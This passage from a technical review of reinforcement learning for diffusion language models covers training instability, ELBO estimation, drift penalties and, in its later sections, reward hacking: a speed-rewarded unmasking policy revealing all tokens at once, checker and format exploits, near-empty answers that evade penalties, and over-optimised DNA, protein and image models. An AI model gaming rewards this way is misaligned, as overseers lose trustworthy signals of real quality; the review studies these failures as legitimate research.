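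Research on ordinary language models suggests the same. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) examines training with a single update per batch, where the ratio is always 1. Clipping then never takes effect, and training can collapse. The paper concludes that the ratio stabilises training because clipping it limits how far the policy moves, and that its other function, correcting for slightly old rollouts, is unnecessary in common settings. If the same holds for diffusion models, a method that removes the noisy ratio still needs another way to limit the updates.

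StableDRL's gains in accuracy are modest. Averaged over three response lengths, it beats the best earlier method by 1.2 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH500, 2.5 on Countdown and 1.5 on Sudoku, and some of the improvement may come from training all the parameters. The conference abstract of *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* reports relative improvements of 6 per cent on MATH500 and 25.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition. On AIME the score rose from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent, or about one more problem out of 30.

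### A mismatch between generation and training

In autoregressive models, training-inference mismatch is mostly numerical. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Even these small differences can ruin a long run. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter language model, the baseline took its ratios entirely from the generation software. The gap between the two sets of log-probabilities grew sharply and the reward crashed. A correction called IcePop delayed the crash until about step 2,700. When the researchers took the current policy's probabilities from the training software instead, the gap stayed near zero and the reward kept improving.

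Diffusion models have a larger mismatch that more precise arithmetic can't remove. The ELBO assumes that tokens are filled in at random, but LLaDA usually fills them in block by block, choosing which to keep by confidence. Neither of the two ELBOs in the ratio therefore describes how the responses were generated.

In the "New York" example, suppose the sampler always fills in the first word first, so that the response has probability 0.20. An update then raises the probability of "York" when both words are hidden from 0.1 to 0.2. The sampler never uses that prediction, so the probability of the response doesn't change and the true ratio is 1. But the ELBO also includes the right-to-left order, whose probability has doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. This raises the ELBO by half of log 2, so the estimated ratio is √2, or about 1.41. Drawing more masked samples would not correct this error.

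Tang and colleagues respond by removing the ratio altogether. Their method, guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD), starts from the policy that maximises reward with penalties for drift from the old policy and the reference model:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x)^(1−β) · π_ref(y | x)^β · exp( ψA )

where ψ controls how strongly the advantage counts. They derive a matching denoiser for this policy, which is a blend of the old and reference denoisers with its log-probabilities shifted by ψA. This reward-shifted copy serves as a teacher, and the current denoiser learns to imitate it on randomly masked versions of each rollout. For one masked sample the loss is

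( u − ψA )² + β · v²

where u is the sum over the hidden tokens of log p(yᵢ | x, z) − log p_old(yᵢ | x, z), and v is the same sum with the reference model in place of the old policy.

With ψ = 2, a response with an advantage of +0.75 has a target of u = 1.5. Ignoring the drift term, this means the denoiser should make the hidden tokens jointly e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as before. For an advantage of −0.25, the factor is about 0.61. The gradient disappears once u reaches its target, and if u overshoots, the gradient pulls it back. The loss therefore limits the size of updates without clipping.

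The exact teacher also contains a normalising constant that, like Z(x) in the derivation of DPO, is infeasible to compute. GDSD's simpler version drops the constant. The other version subtracts from each log-probability the average over the whole vocabulary at that position. This centring removes the constant because it is the same for every response. Tang and colleagues added centring because the scale of the network's outputs can otherwise drift over many rounds of training.

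GDSD is closer to earlier methods than it looks. At the first update on a batch, u is zero, so apart from the drift term the gradient of the simpler version is proportional to

A · gradient of Σ log p(yᵢ | x, z)

which is the policy gradient with a one-sample ELBO estimate, only without the weight 1/t. The differences appear in later updates, where GRPO multiplies by a noisy exponential and GDSD moves towards a fixed target.

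The derivation assumes that all the models share the same random masking process, which is common practice. It also treats the denoiser's predictions as exact conditional probabilities of a single distribution over responses, which would require the probability of a response to be the same whatever order its tokens are filled in. Finally, it assumes that a denoiser that predicts hidden tokens independently can represent the teacher, although the advantage applies to the whole response. If "kitchen table" is right and "kitchen counter" is wrong, raising the probability of "kitchen" while both words are hidden makes both phrases more likely.

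GDSD keeps the mismatch out of the loss, because the target for a given response doesn't depend on how often the sampler produces that response. Tang and colleagues write that GDSD bypasses the mismatch entirely, but the sampler still matters when the denoiser can't fit every target. In that case, how often the sampler produces each response determines which targets matter most. The derivation also doesn't show that applying confidence-based decoding to the teacher would produce the ideal policy's responses.

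The method was tested on LLaDA and on Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model. The scores below are averages over responses of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The best earlier method is SPG on GSM8K and HumanEval-Plus, and ESPO on the other benchmarks.

| Model and task | Best earlier method | GDSD, constant dropped | GDSD, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, Sudoku | 71.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream, Countdown | 66.8 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
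| LLaDA, Sudoku | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 84.2 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval-Plus | 35.0 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 42.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 |

The largest gain, 19.6 points on Sudoku with Dream, comes about equally from the new loss and centring. On Countdown with Dream, the new loss alone adds less than a point and centring adds 16. That result is stronger evidence for controlling the scale of the outputs than for removing the ratio. On LLaDA the gains are much smaller, and centring lowers three of the six scores. Tang and colleagues suspect that centring fits the training reward better but may overfit to it. Their method's reward curves for LLaDA on GSM8K, Countdown and programming are steadier than those of the ELBO-based methods, which supports the stability claim more directly than the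 test scores do.

Wang and colleagues instead deal with the mismatch at its source, since TraceRL trains on the path that the model actually followed.

### Concentration on a few denoising paths

Training can also fail without any fall in reward. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes "trajectory locking", in which the policy increasingly concentrates its probability on a few denoising paths and stops finding other correct solutions.

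The reward depends only on the finished response. If two paths lead to the same correct answer, the expected reward is the same however the policy divides its probability between them, so the objective does not prevent the policy from losing one of them. The updates still favour one path, because the policy learns only from the paths it samples.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a policy follows one successful path with probability 0.3, another with 0.1, and fails the rest of the time, so that its average reward is 0.4. If each path has its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, the policy gradient raises a path's score in proportion to

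probability of the path × (its reward − average reward)

The push is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the first path and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the second. Both paths lead to success, but the first was already more common, so it gets three times the push and its lead widens with every update.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a model can't produce more distinct solutions than it has denoising paths. The theorem is correct, but the limit is very loose because many paths can lead to the same response. A sampler that allows only one path per response can still write many different responses, so losing paths is harmful only if the policy also loses distinct solutions. Measuring that loss requires looking at the responses.

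For this purpose they use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. With n responses of which c are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, pass@1 is 25 per cent and pass@2 is 45 per cent. A policy that has settled on one approach per problem tends to do well at k = 1 and to gain little from further attempts, because it repeats its mistakes.

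Their alternative to ordinary reward maximisation, TraFL, aims for a fixed distribution of the same form as the ideal policy behind DPO. Its basic loss is

( log P(path | x) − log P_ref(path | x) − r/β + log Z(x) )²

where Z(x) is again the normalising constant. Suppose the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, and r/β is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then Z is 0.25 · e² + 0.75 = 2.6. Every correct response should become e²/2.6 = 2.8 times as probable and every wrong one 0.38 times, which raises the success rate to 71 per cent. The correct responses keep their relative shares, so a rare but valid solution stays as common, relative to the others, as it was in the reference model.

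A small network learns to predict log Z(x) from the prompt. DMPO also targets a reweighted distribution, but normalises its weights over the current batch of rollouts. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that this allows the concentration to return, because a solution missing from the batch has no influence on the update.

In practice, TraFL replaces path probabilities with the average log-probability per hidden token in randomly masked versions of the finished response, which is the ELBO divided by the response's length. The training loss therefore compares whole responses and has no term that preserves a variety of paths. Dividing by length also changes the target, because the same change in this average multiplies a long response's probability by far more than a short one's.

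Ahmadi and colleagues trained LLaDA with TraFL on mathematics and programming, and compared the result with public versions of LLaDA trained with ESPO and JustGRPO. They sampled up to 16 responses per problem at three temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. TraFL improved on the original LLaDA at every number of samples and every temperature. It was the only one of the three methods to beat the original model on every benchmark at both response lengths. Ratings by an AI judge suggested that its correct answers covered a wider range of approaches.

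This supports TraFL as a way to keep solutions varied, but it is less direct evidence for trajectory locking. Pass@k and the judge both evaluate finished responses, and a policy's answers can become less varied for reasons unrelated to denoising paths. Autoregressive models, for example, have only one path per response and can still become repetitive under reinforcement learning.

### Variance from the way the model generates responses

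The methods above change the loss, but *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* proposes Spatio-Temporal Pruning, which changes the rollouts instead.

The spatial part copies about 5 per cent of the tokens from a response the model generated earlier into the new rollout, and the policy fills in the rest. It never copies tokens from the final answer, since the policy could then get the reward without solving the problem. The temporal part ends generation early by filling all the remaining masks in one step when about 5 per cent of the denoising process remains.

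The paper proves that this lowers the variance of the ELBO estimate, because the estimate then sums over fewer tokens. Fixing 5 per cent of the tokens is predicted to reduce the variance from the choice of hidden tokens by only about 5 per cent. In the proof, the whole reduction comes from the spatial part, because tokens filled in at the last step enter the ELBO like any others.

The experiments on the MATH benchmark don't match this account:

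| Training | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with ELBO | 34.2 | 35.0 hours |
| Spatial pruning only | 35.2 | 28.5 hours |
| Temporal pruning only | 36.6 | 28.4 hours |
| Both | 36.2 | 27.4 hours |

Temporal pruning gave the best accuracy, although according to the proof it does not reduce variance. The variance reduction in the theorem therefore probably did not cause the improvement. On Countdown, the full method reached 66.0 per cent, compared with 36.3 per cent for GRPO with the ELBO. Copied tokens give the policy a head start on a hard puzzle, which may explain more of that gain than lower variance does.

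The researchers also tracked the variance over 1,000 training steps on MATH and found that it was consistently lower with pruning, with fewer extreme values. They calculated it from the ELBO estimates of the sampled responses, so it may include real differences between responses as well as masking noise. Pruning also adds its own mismatch, because the policy would not have produced a rollout with copied tokens unaided. The best-supported benefit of pruning is that it saves time. No experiment has yet shown it preventing collapse in a setting where ordinary training collapses.

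### What to record during training

Instability is easier to diagnose when researchers log more than the reward. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) log more in CAPR, a reinforcement learning method that uses the denoising path to estimate which parts of a response mattered. CAPR records how confident and how stable each position's prediction is from step to step. It branches into two continuations halfway through generation, so it computes the first half only once. A small value network takes these records as input at the end of each block and redistributes the whole response's advantage among its blocks.

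The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA and a mixture-of-experts version, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The table shows some of the measurements they logged. The last three columns cover the 200 steps up to the selected peak, and the drift and gradient figures are medians.

| Model and task | Peak reward | Average reward | Drift from reference (KL) | Gradient size |
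|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Mixture of experts, Sudoku | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.13 |
| Mixture of experts, Countdown | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Mixture of experts, GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Mixture of experts, MATH500 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

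The mixture-of-experts model reached a higher peak reward on Sudoku than the dense model, but its average reward was lower and its drift was more than three times as large. Khandelwal and Gupta used such figures to choose their settings, including the weight of a small loss in CAPR that trains the policy to repeat its own successful responses. One weight gave a peak reward of 1.00 on Sudoku and a drift of 1.15, while a larger weight gave a peak of 0.90 and a drift of 0.21. The average reward over the last 200 steps was 0.83 with both weights, so they chose the larger one because it led to less drift.

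They also log a measure of outliers, because average drift can stay small while a few tokens become far more probable than under the reference model. For each token, they take the log of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the reference model, subtract the response's average, divide by the standard deviation, and penalise only values above 1. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents the overall measure from exceeding 1, even if all the deviations become a hundred times larger, so the fact that it stayed bounded is not the sign of stability they take it to be. The largest raw ratio in each batch would be a better warning.

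Each possible cause of instability can be monitored during training. Counting gradient spikes would reveal noisy ratios. Zhong and colleagues count a spike when a step's gradient is more than 1.3 times the average of the previous 50. To detect a growing mismatch, a trainer could occasionally compare the ELBO of a few rollouts with their exact log-probability, computed by replaying generation. Measuring pass@k at several values of k would show a loss of variety that the average reward does not show. Estimating the ELBO of the same response several times, as *LLaDA 1.5* did for preference scores, separates masking noise from real differences between responses.

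### Best checkpoints and hidden collapses

Lin and colleagues report BGPO's score at its best checkpoint, and Singh and Belilovsky do the same for PACT, choosing from 36 checkpoints per run. A method that reaches 87 per cent at step 200 and falls to 10 per cent by step 400 therefore gets the same score as one that stays at 87 per cent.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set also inflates the score. If 36 checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be on average 2.1 points above the true level. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap will be more than 6 points. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours methods whose scores fluctuate more, even when every method has the same number of checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint on separate problems and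 then testing it once would remove this bias, and reporting the final checkpoint as well would show whether performance had collapsed.

Full training curves show whether a peak lasts, provided they continue well beyond it. Lin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, Khandelwal and Gupta, and Zhong and colleagues publish reward curves. Those from Zhong and colleagues run to about 1,000 steps and include the failures of competing methods, although one comparison uses different tasks, with GRPO on GSM8K and StableDRL on Countdown. CAPR's table stops at the selected peak, so only the curves could show a later decline. Even 1,000 steps may be too few, since IcePop delayed a crash until step 2,700 in *Ring-Zero*. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* reports scores from the final checkpoint, which is stricter than reporting the peak.

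Repeated runs with different random seeds would show whether a collapse is typical of a method or an accident of one run. They are rare because each run takes a lot of compute. Lin and colleagues report none, and each of CAPR's eight runs uses a different combination of model and task. *LLaDA 1.5* repeated its training with three seeds, but it learned from a fixed set of preference pairs, so it had no rollouts that could cause instability. A few seeds also give weaker evidence about stability than about average scores. If a method collapses in none of three runs, its true collapse rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ten runs without a collapse would lower that limit to 26 per cent.

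## Reward hacking in diffusion language models

A stable run with a rising reward can still produce a worse model. The reward stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether people find an answer useful, and training may raise the reward without improving what it stands for. In a diffusion language model, training can also exploit the estimate of a response's probability.

### Flawed rewards, checkers and estimates

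A policy exploits a reward model when it finds responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a user asks when the sun sets in Oslo in late June. A good answer is "At about a quarter to eleven". If the reward model has learned that people tend to prefer long, friendly answers, the policy may praise the question and explain how latitude affects daylight without giving a time. *RLAR* (2026), a paper on reward systems for ordinary language models, reports a milder effect, in which models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote responses 30 per cent longer than models trained partly on fixed rules.

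A policy can also exploit a program that checks answers. If a Countdown problem gives the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 16, the correct answer is 3 + 5 + 8. A checker that verifies the total but not which numbers the policy used would give "8 + 8" the same reward. The policy can exploit a bonus for correct formatting in a similar way, because a wrong answer in the right format still earns some reward.

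Finally, training can improve the estimated objective without changing the text the model generates, although this isn't strictly reward hacking because the measured reward doesn't rise. Suppose "New York" is a wrong answer, and the sampler always fills in the first word first and writes "New York" with probability 0.20. An update lowers the probability of "York" when both words are hidden from 0.1 to 0.02. The ELBO falls from −2.07 to −2.87, as if the response had become less than half as likely. But the sampler never uses that prediction, so it still writes "New York" with probability 0.20.

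When a policy exploits a reward model or a checker, the training reward rises, but a better judge or a stricter program does not confirm the improvement. If training exploits the estimate instead, the loss improves while the reward on fresh rollouts stays flat. Researchers can see this in online reinforcement learning, but preference training on fixed pairs produces no rollouts to check. LLaDA 1.5 may be an example, since it beat the original LLaDA on two benchmarks with random-order sampling but did worse on both with confidence-based sampling.

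### Direct evidence

There is very little direct evidence of reward hacking in diffusion language models. The clearest case comes from Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, and involves the unmasking process rather than the wording of responses. They left LLaDA's denoiser unchanged and trained a separate network, less than 0.01 per cent of its size, to decide which positions to reveal at each step so that the model would answer mathematics problems correctly in few steps.

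Their first reward was

correctness − α · (steps used / maximum steps)

With this reward, the network learned to reveal every token at once, which cut the number of steps to the minimum for all problems. The answers were often wrong, but the training reward kept rising.

This happens because the trainer compares each answer with the others in its group. For example, if four wrong answers use 10, 50, 100 and 200 of 256 steps and α = 1, their rewards are −0.04, −0.20, −0.39 and −0.78, and their advantages are +0.31, +0.16, −0.04 and −0.43. The trainer therefore reinforces the fastest wrong answer most. Early in training, most groups contain only wrong answers, so the network can learn only to answer faster.

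Jazbec and colleagues solved this by multiplying the terms:

correctness · (1 − steps used / maximum steps)^α

Every wrong answer now gets zero reward, so speed affects the reward only among correct answers. The same change would work for a format bonus.

No published study appears to have trained a general-purpose diffusion language model on a learned reward and tracked an independent measure of quality as the policy drifted. Most reinforcement learning experiments on these models reward correct answers to arithmetic problems and puzzles. The best evidence on learned rewards therefore comes from diffusion models that generate other things.

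### Over-optimisation in DNA and protein models

The models most similar to diffusion language models are discrete diffusion models for biology, which fill in masked letters of DNA or protein sequences. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) trained such models with DRAKES, which backpropagates the reward gradient through the denoising steps. They tested it mainly on DNA and proteins, but also tried it on text to reduce toxicity.

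To draw a letter at random, a program can add Gumbel noise to each letter's log-probability and pick the letter with the largest total. Picking the largest has no useful gradient, so DRAKES replaces it with a softmax, which turns the totals into a blend of all the letters. If the totals for A, C, G and T are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the blend at temperature 1 is 64 per cent A, 24 per cent C, 9 per cent G and 3 per cent T. At temperature 0.25 it is 98 per cent A, which is close to picking A outright. The reward model scores the blended sequence, and the gradient flows back through every blend to the denoiser.

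To save memory, Wang and colleagues truncate this gradient to 50 of the 128 steps for DNA and 25 of the 50 for proteins. By the earlier estimate for LLaDA, storing 50 steps of a 512-token text would take about 13 GB, compared with 68 GB for 256 steps. Training LLaDA this way would also require a reward model that accepts blended tokens, which in practice means one with LLaDA's vocabulary.

The reward for DNA was the predicted activity of enhancers, short sequences that switch genes on. For proteins, it was predicted stability, and the sequence also had to fold into a given shape. Wang and colleagues trained each model with and without a penalty for drift from the pretrained model, then applied tests that the reward did not cover:

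| Measure | Before training | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA: activity, second reward model | 0.17 | 5.61 | 6.44 |
| DNA: passes independent classifier | 1.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| DNA: correlation with real active enhancers | −0.06 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Protein: predicted to be stable | 36.6% | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| Protein: predicted to fold correctly | 90.9% | 91.8% | 34.1% |
| Protein: both | 34.4% | 78.6% | 34.1% |

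Without the penalty, every protein counted as stable but only a third folded correctly, so the overall success rate was no better than before training. All these results are computer predictions, but the pattern held across three random seeds.

The DNA results also show that a second reward model can fail to detect over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues trained the second model on different chromosomes from the first, but it still gave the over-optimised sequences higher scores, which they attribute to similar regions on all the chromosomes. Other kinds of tests did reveal the problem, including the correlation with real enhancers and the classifier trained on a different type of measurement. Two text reward models trained on similar preference data could also share mistakes.

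The number of steps kept in the gradient also affected quality. For DNA, keeping 25 steps instead of 50 raised predicted activity to 6.17 but lowered the correlation with real enhancers to 0.57. Keeping 75 steps lowered both measures, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder optimisation. Shortening the gradient to save memory may therefore also change how far the model over-optimises.

### Image and video models

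Much of the research on reward hacking in diffusion models concerns images and video. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, trained NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video models on learned rewards and asked people to compare the results. After 256 iterations, two existing methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, had raised the reward, but people preferred the original model's videos. DanceGRPO produced garish, over-stylised videos, and FlowGRPO produced blurred and jittery ones.

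FlowGRPO penalises the policy's drift from the reference model, averaged over the policy's own samples. Ye and colleagues argue that this penalty fails because the policy moves into regions where the reference model has had little training and is therefore unreliable. When they made the penalty much stronger, the measured drift levelled off, but noise still appeared in the videos later in training.

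Their alternative, DDRL, keeps training the policy on real or synthetic data. In simplified form, it minimises

ordinary diffusion loss on the data − A · log-probability of a denoising step

Up to a constant, the first term is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the data instead of the policy's own samples. The trainer doesn't need a reference model in memory.

One experiment rewarded an image model for rendering text legibly. The vote margin is the share of comparisons a method won against DDRL minus the share it lost, and ImageReward is a learned measure that none of the methods trained on:

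| Method | Text reward | Vote margin | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.566 | – | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.80 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 1.14 |

The older methods simplified the images and filled them with large, centred captions. DDRL's reward was about 0.02 lower, but it avoided most of this damage.

The human comparisons make this unusually strong evidence that learned rewards can mislead, although the roughly 9,600 votes came from only fifteen researchers. The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker because DanceGRPO had no drift penalty in these experiments, so its failures can't show that the usual penalty is unreliable.

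In theory, the forward penalty is also smaller for hacked responses. Suppose a policy produces a particular hacked response 10 per cent of the time, while the reference model produces it once in a million, and the two otherwise behave alike. The exact forward divergence is about 0.11, while the usual divergence is about 1.06. DDRL's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as a more reliable penalty or the steady supply of good examples.

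Another possible defence is to combine rewards. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion models using GenEval, a program that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, as a reward. With this reward alone, the models drew the objects but often left out the background. Adding a learned model of human preference made the scenes richer again, but the shortcuts could still return with long enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. They support these claims with example images, but not with human ratings or a count of how often the shortcuts occurred.

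Combining rewards may not be enough, because averaging can't correct a mistake that all the rewards share. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects such as duplicated limbs. Even the best reward model scored the clean image higher only 68 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, and the figure for a widely used preference model was 53 per cent. Hong and colleagues trained an autoregressive image model, so these problems are not limited to diffusion.

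### Whether the findings carry over to text

Reward hacking almost certainly affects diffusion language models too. A text reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy trained against it learns to exploit its errors, whatever the policy's architecture. Methods without a separate reward model have a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods over-optimise autoregressive models.

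The reference model can be unreliable for text too. Language models often predict that repetition will continue. Once a response contains "very very very very", the reference model may assign another "very" a high probability, so each further repetition makes the text worse but adds little to the drift penalty. This can also happen in autoregressive models, but in a diffusion model, text to the right can cause repetition too.

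The size of the effect probably does not carry over to diffusion language models. An image model can raise its reward by changing thousands of pixel values slightly, whereas a text model has to change whole tokens. DRAKES also trains the policy with the reward model's gradient, which shows how to raise the score. The reinforcement learning methods commonly used for LLaDA receive only the score, so they may find the reward model's weaknesses more slowly. Text tasks also often have answers that a program can check, unlike most judgements about images.

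DDRL's remedy should be easy to adapt. A masked diffusion model's diffusion loss is the masked-prediction loss from supervised training, so a trainer could add batches of good responses to reinforcement learning. *LLaDA 1.5* already used a small supervised loss for stability. Ye and colleagues also found that when a model's diffusion loss on data had risen by more than 10 per cent, its outputs were mostly hacked. The same loss on held-out text would take little compute to measure and would serve as a warning sign for LLaDA, though the threshold would need retesting.

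### A drift penalty that is itself an estimate

The usual defence against reward hacking in RLHF is a KL penalty, which trainers estimate from samples even for autoregressive models. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that some of these estimators give biased gradients and can make training unstable. An autoregressive model gives the exact log-probability of each sampled response, but a diffusion model usually gives only a lower bound (the ELBO), and drawing more responses doesn't remove the error this introduces.

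Write G(y) for the gap between a response's true log-probability and its ELBO under the policy, and G_ref(y) for the same gap under the reference model. Then

estimated drift = true drift − [ G(y) − G_ref(y) ]

If the gap between the policy's log-likelihood and its ELBO grows during training, the estimated drift from the reference model is too low. Suppose the reference model generates "New York" with probability 0.20 from left to right and 0.08 from right to left, and training changes these to 0.64 and 0.025. The product is 0.016 in both cases, so the ELBO is the same and the estimated drift is zero. But the response is now 2.4 times as likely if the sampler picks the order at random, and 3.2 times as likely if it always generates from left to right.

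Small errors add up in a long response. If the gap grew by only 0.02 per token, the penalty would miss about 5 units of drift over 256 tokens. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 0.5 too small, which is large compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The mismatch between the ELBO and the sampler, which Tang and colleagues describe, worsens the problem.

The one-pass estimate in diffu-GRPO misses even more drift because it uses only the predictions made while the whole response is hidden. For example, training could raise the probability of "York" after "New" from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the measured drift, even though the response would become almost twice as likely when generated from left to right.

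Nobody appears to have measured such hidden drift in a full-sized language model. It may not stay completely hidden, because the same weights produce all the denoiser's predictions, so a change in one context usually affects others. In the DRAKES experiment, the pretrained model's ELBO for the DNA sequences fell from −264 with the penalty to −281 without it, so the ELBO detected that kind of over-optimisation. The estimate can also overstate the drift if the gap shrinks. ESPO's squared penalty counts masking noise as drift even when the two models are identical on average, unless shared masks cancel the noise.

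A penalty on the whole denoising path would be safer. It compares the two denoisers at the states the policy visits, as DRAKES does. Drift along the path is never less than drift in the finished responses, so on average this penalty can't understate the drift in those responses. However, this guarantee holds only if the penalty accounts for the choice of positions as well as tokens. If the sampler chooses positions by confidence, a penalty on tokens alone can miss some drift.

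The effect of a drift penalty also depends on the reference model. The LLaDA experiments in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) synchronise the reference model every 64 steps. A drift penalty against such a reference would limit how far the policy moves in each 64-step stretch, but not over the whole run.

Even an exact KL penalty may only delay reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied autoregressive models, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the training data for smaller reward models. At a given drift from the initial policy, policies trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the smaller reward model but no better on the gold one. Liang and colleagues likewise found that image models trained with and without the penalty looked similarly hacked once they reached the same reward.

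The DRAKES results, where the penalty more than doubled the success rate for proteins, seem to contradict this. But Wang and colleagues compared the runs after the same amount of training, not at the same reward or drift. The penalty may have worked by stopping the model earlier on a similar path. This would still be useful, but a developer would have to know when to stop.

### Early endings and padding

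LLaDA can produce answers that are too short, and this weakness could become a shortcut to reward. During supervised training, the developers fill the unused positions after each response with end-of-text markers, so the model learns that late positions almost always hold this marker and predicts it there with great confidence. A sampler that keeps the most confident predictions first places end markers at the far end, which makes end markers more likely just before them. The markers can spread backwards until they leave hardly any room for the answer.

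Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, measured the effect by fine-tuning LLaDA's base model with two kinds of padding. One repeated the end marker, as LLaDA does. The other used the end marker once and then cycled through seven special padding tokens. The responses had 1,024 available positions and no blocks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, repeated end marker | Average tokens | Accuracy, varied padding | Average tokens |
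|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.9% | 1.4 | 34.3% | 285.7 |
| GSM8K | 40.2% | 10.6 | 79.6% | 115.7 |
| HumanEval | 20.7% | 13.7 | 40.2% | 129.3 |

With the repeated marker, dividing the response into 16 blocks restored most of the accuracy, which is one reason LLaDA's developers use blocks. *BackPlay* (2026) fixes the problem another way, by masking at most the first 16 end markers after a response during supervised training.

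Kim and colleagues do not describe any reinforcement learning, so we can only infer whether a policy would use early endings to gain reward. A reward model might penalise unsafe or incorrect statements but give little credit for being helpful. Asked how to store bleach safely, a policy trained with it could answer "Sure." and fill the rest with end markers, which avoids any mistake. An autoregressive model could learn the same shortcut, but LLaDA already produces near-empty answers in some settings, so its rollouts would include them from the start. The KL penalty would offer little protection, because the reference model also assigns these answers high probability.

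The shrinking responses that Lee and colleagues observed were not reward hacking, since short answers did not receive higher rewards, but they show that LLaDA can collapse toward short answers under pressure. Training can also correct this tendency. Jazbec and colleagues found that a confidence-based sampler without blocks tended to work backwards from the padding, but one of their trained networks learned to fill in earlier positions first.

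Many reward models have the opposite bias and prefer longer answers. A fixed response length limits how far a diffusion model can exploit this. With 256 positions, a policy that averages 200 tokens can lengthen its answers by at most 28 per cent. Block-wise models that add blocks until an end marker appears are not limited as tightly. Correcting the reward for length may not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

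Padding can also distort the drift measurement. Suppose a 100-token answer has drifted by 20 units, or 0.2 per token. Dividing by all 1,024 positions instead gives about 0.02, which looks harmless. Trainers should therefore average over only the tokens before the first end marker, and record the number of those tokens alongside the reward.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could repeat the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with a diffusion language model. A strong gold reward model would label pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model would learn from those labels. The researchers would then train a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of equal size against the smaller reward model, and score their responses with both reward models.

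Earlier work suggests what the gold score should look like. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it roughly follows

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to its starting level at about 55. The smaller reward model's score would typically still be high by then. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the same formula fits DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score, so the experiment could include *LLaDA 1.5*'s form of preference training as well.

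Measuring drift would need the most care. If the ELBO estimate showed only half the true drift, the diffusion model's gold score would appear to peak at a drift of 3.7 instead of 7.4, and the model would seem to over-optimise twice as quickly as the autoregressive one even if the two behaved identically. The researchers should therefore use a sampler with a fixed rule for choosing positions and compute exact log-probabilities by replaying generation. The policy's own log-probabilities are available from the rollout, so only the reference model needs a replay, which takes about as many passes as generating the response. Plotting the ELBO estimate next to the exact value would show whether the penalty understates drift.

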